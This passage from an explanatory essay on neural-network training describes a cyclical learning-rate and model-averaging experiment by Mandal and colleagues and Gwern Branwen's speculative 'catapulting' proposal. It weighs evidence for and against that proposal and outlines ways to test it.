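In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further, training a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or 18 parameters per token. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Starting in the second cycle or later, each new copy also learned from the previous copy's predictions. They then averaged the copies, giving more weight to those that improved the combined predictions.

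After a total of 256 passes, this method had a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for an average of eight separately trained models. It matched their loss after about 56 passes. When the models didn't learn from earlier copies, the loss was 3.028. These results support averaging as a use for spare capacity, but the researchers didn't examine whether the models formed coarser features.

### A proposal to go much further

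The essayist Gwern Branwen proposes a far more extreme version in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026). Branwen suggests training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of diverse, heavily filtered text. The model would have at least 100,000 parameters per word, thousands of times the ratio that Mandal and colleagues used. During training, the learning rate would repeatedly rise to a high level and fall again.

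Branwen argues that a network trained in the usual way settles on the nearest solution that fits the training data, which is a mixture of memorised examples and shortcuts. A vastly larger network would have smooth paths from that solution to others, and high learning rates would push it along them. Training on a small, diverse dataset would give it little to memorise and few repeated patterns to exploit. Branwen calls the jump to a distant solution "catapulting" and compares it with grokking. Part of the motivation is that human brains have far more connections than language models have parameters, yet people learn from much less text and forget most of it.

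If this is right, such a model would store few facts and appear to be failing for much of its training. It would then start to do unusually well on hard problems and become robust to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors).

Branwen describes the proposal as speculative, and nobody appears to have tested it at anything like this scale. Some evidence counts against it. Varma and colleagues found that a network went back to memorising when its training set was too small. Branwen's small dataset could have the same effect, unless high learning rates change which solution the network learns. A small dataset is also more likely to leave out cases that would distinguish a real feature from a shortcut. Jha and colleagues found that training on unfiltered web text once gave better results than training on strictly filtered text 32 times, though they thought moderate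 filtering would probably beat both.

The experiment by Mandal and colleagues comes closest to a partial test because it combined many parameters per token, strong regularisation and a cyclical learning rate. They reported gradual gains, not a sudden change, and found that models from very late cycles were individually worse. But their model was thousands of times smaller than Branwen's, and they tested it on text from the same source as the training data and on easy questions, both cases where Branwen expects little benefit.

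Branwen suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would pick the hardest 0.1% of problems for an existing model, keep them out of training, and compare how quickly errors on them fall as models grow. Suppose each doubling in size cuts these errors by 10% with ordinary training and by 30% with the new method, but the new method starts with twice as many errors. The new method would be ahead after three doublings, even though it would look much worse in a test at the smallest size. Researchers could then examine the successful models to see whether they had learned a general procedure for arithmetic.

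A full test would be expensive but possible. Training a 10-trillion-parameter model for 1,200 passes over 100 million words would take about as much computing as the main training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

Branwen also proposes testing small image networks for resistance to adversarial examples, and expects that even a tiny network might become robust with the right learning-rate schedule. That result would be evidence that the schedule works, but it wouldn't show that spare capacity matters. To test that, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes on the same data, tune the schedule separately for each, and compare them on hard problems unlike those in training. If the small networks improved as much as the large ones, the schedule would be enough to explain the gain.
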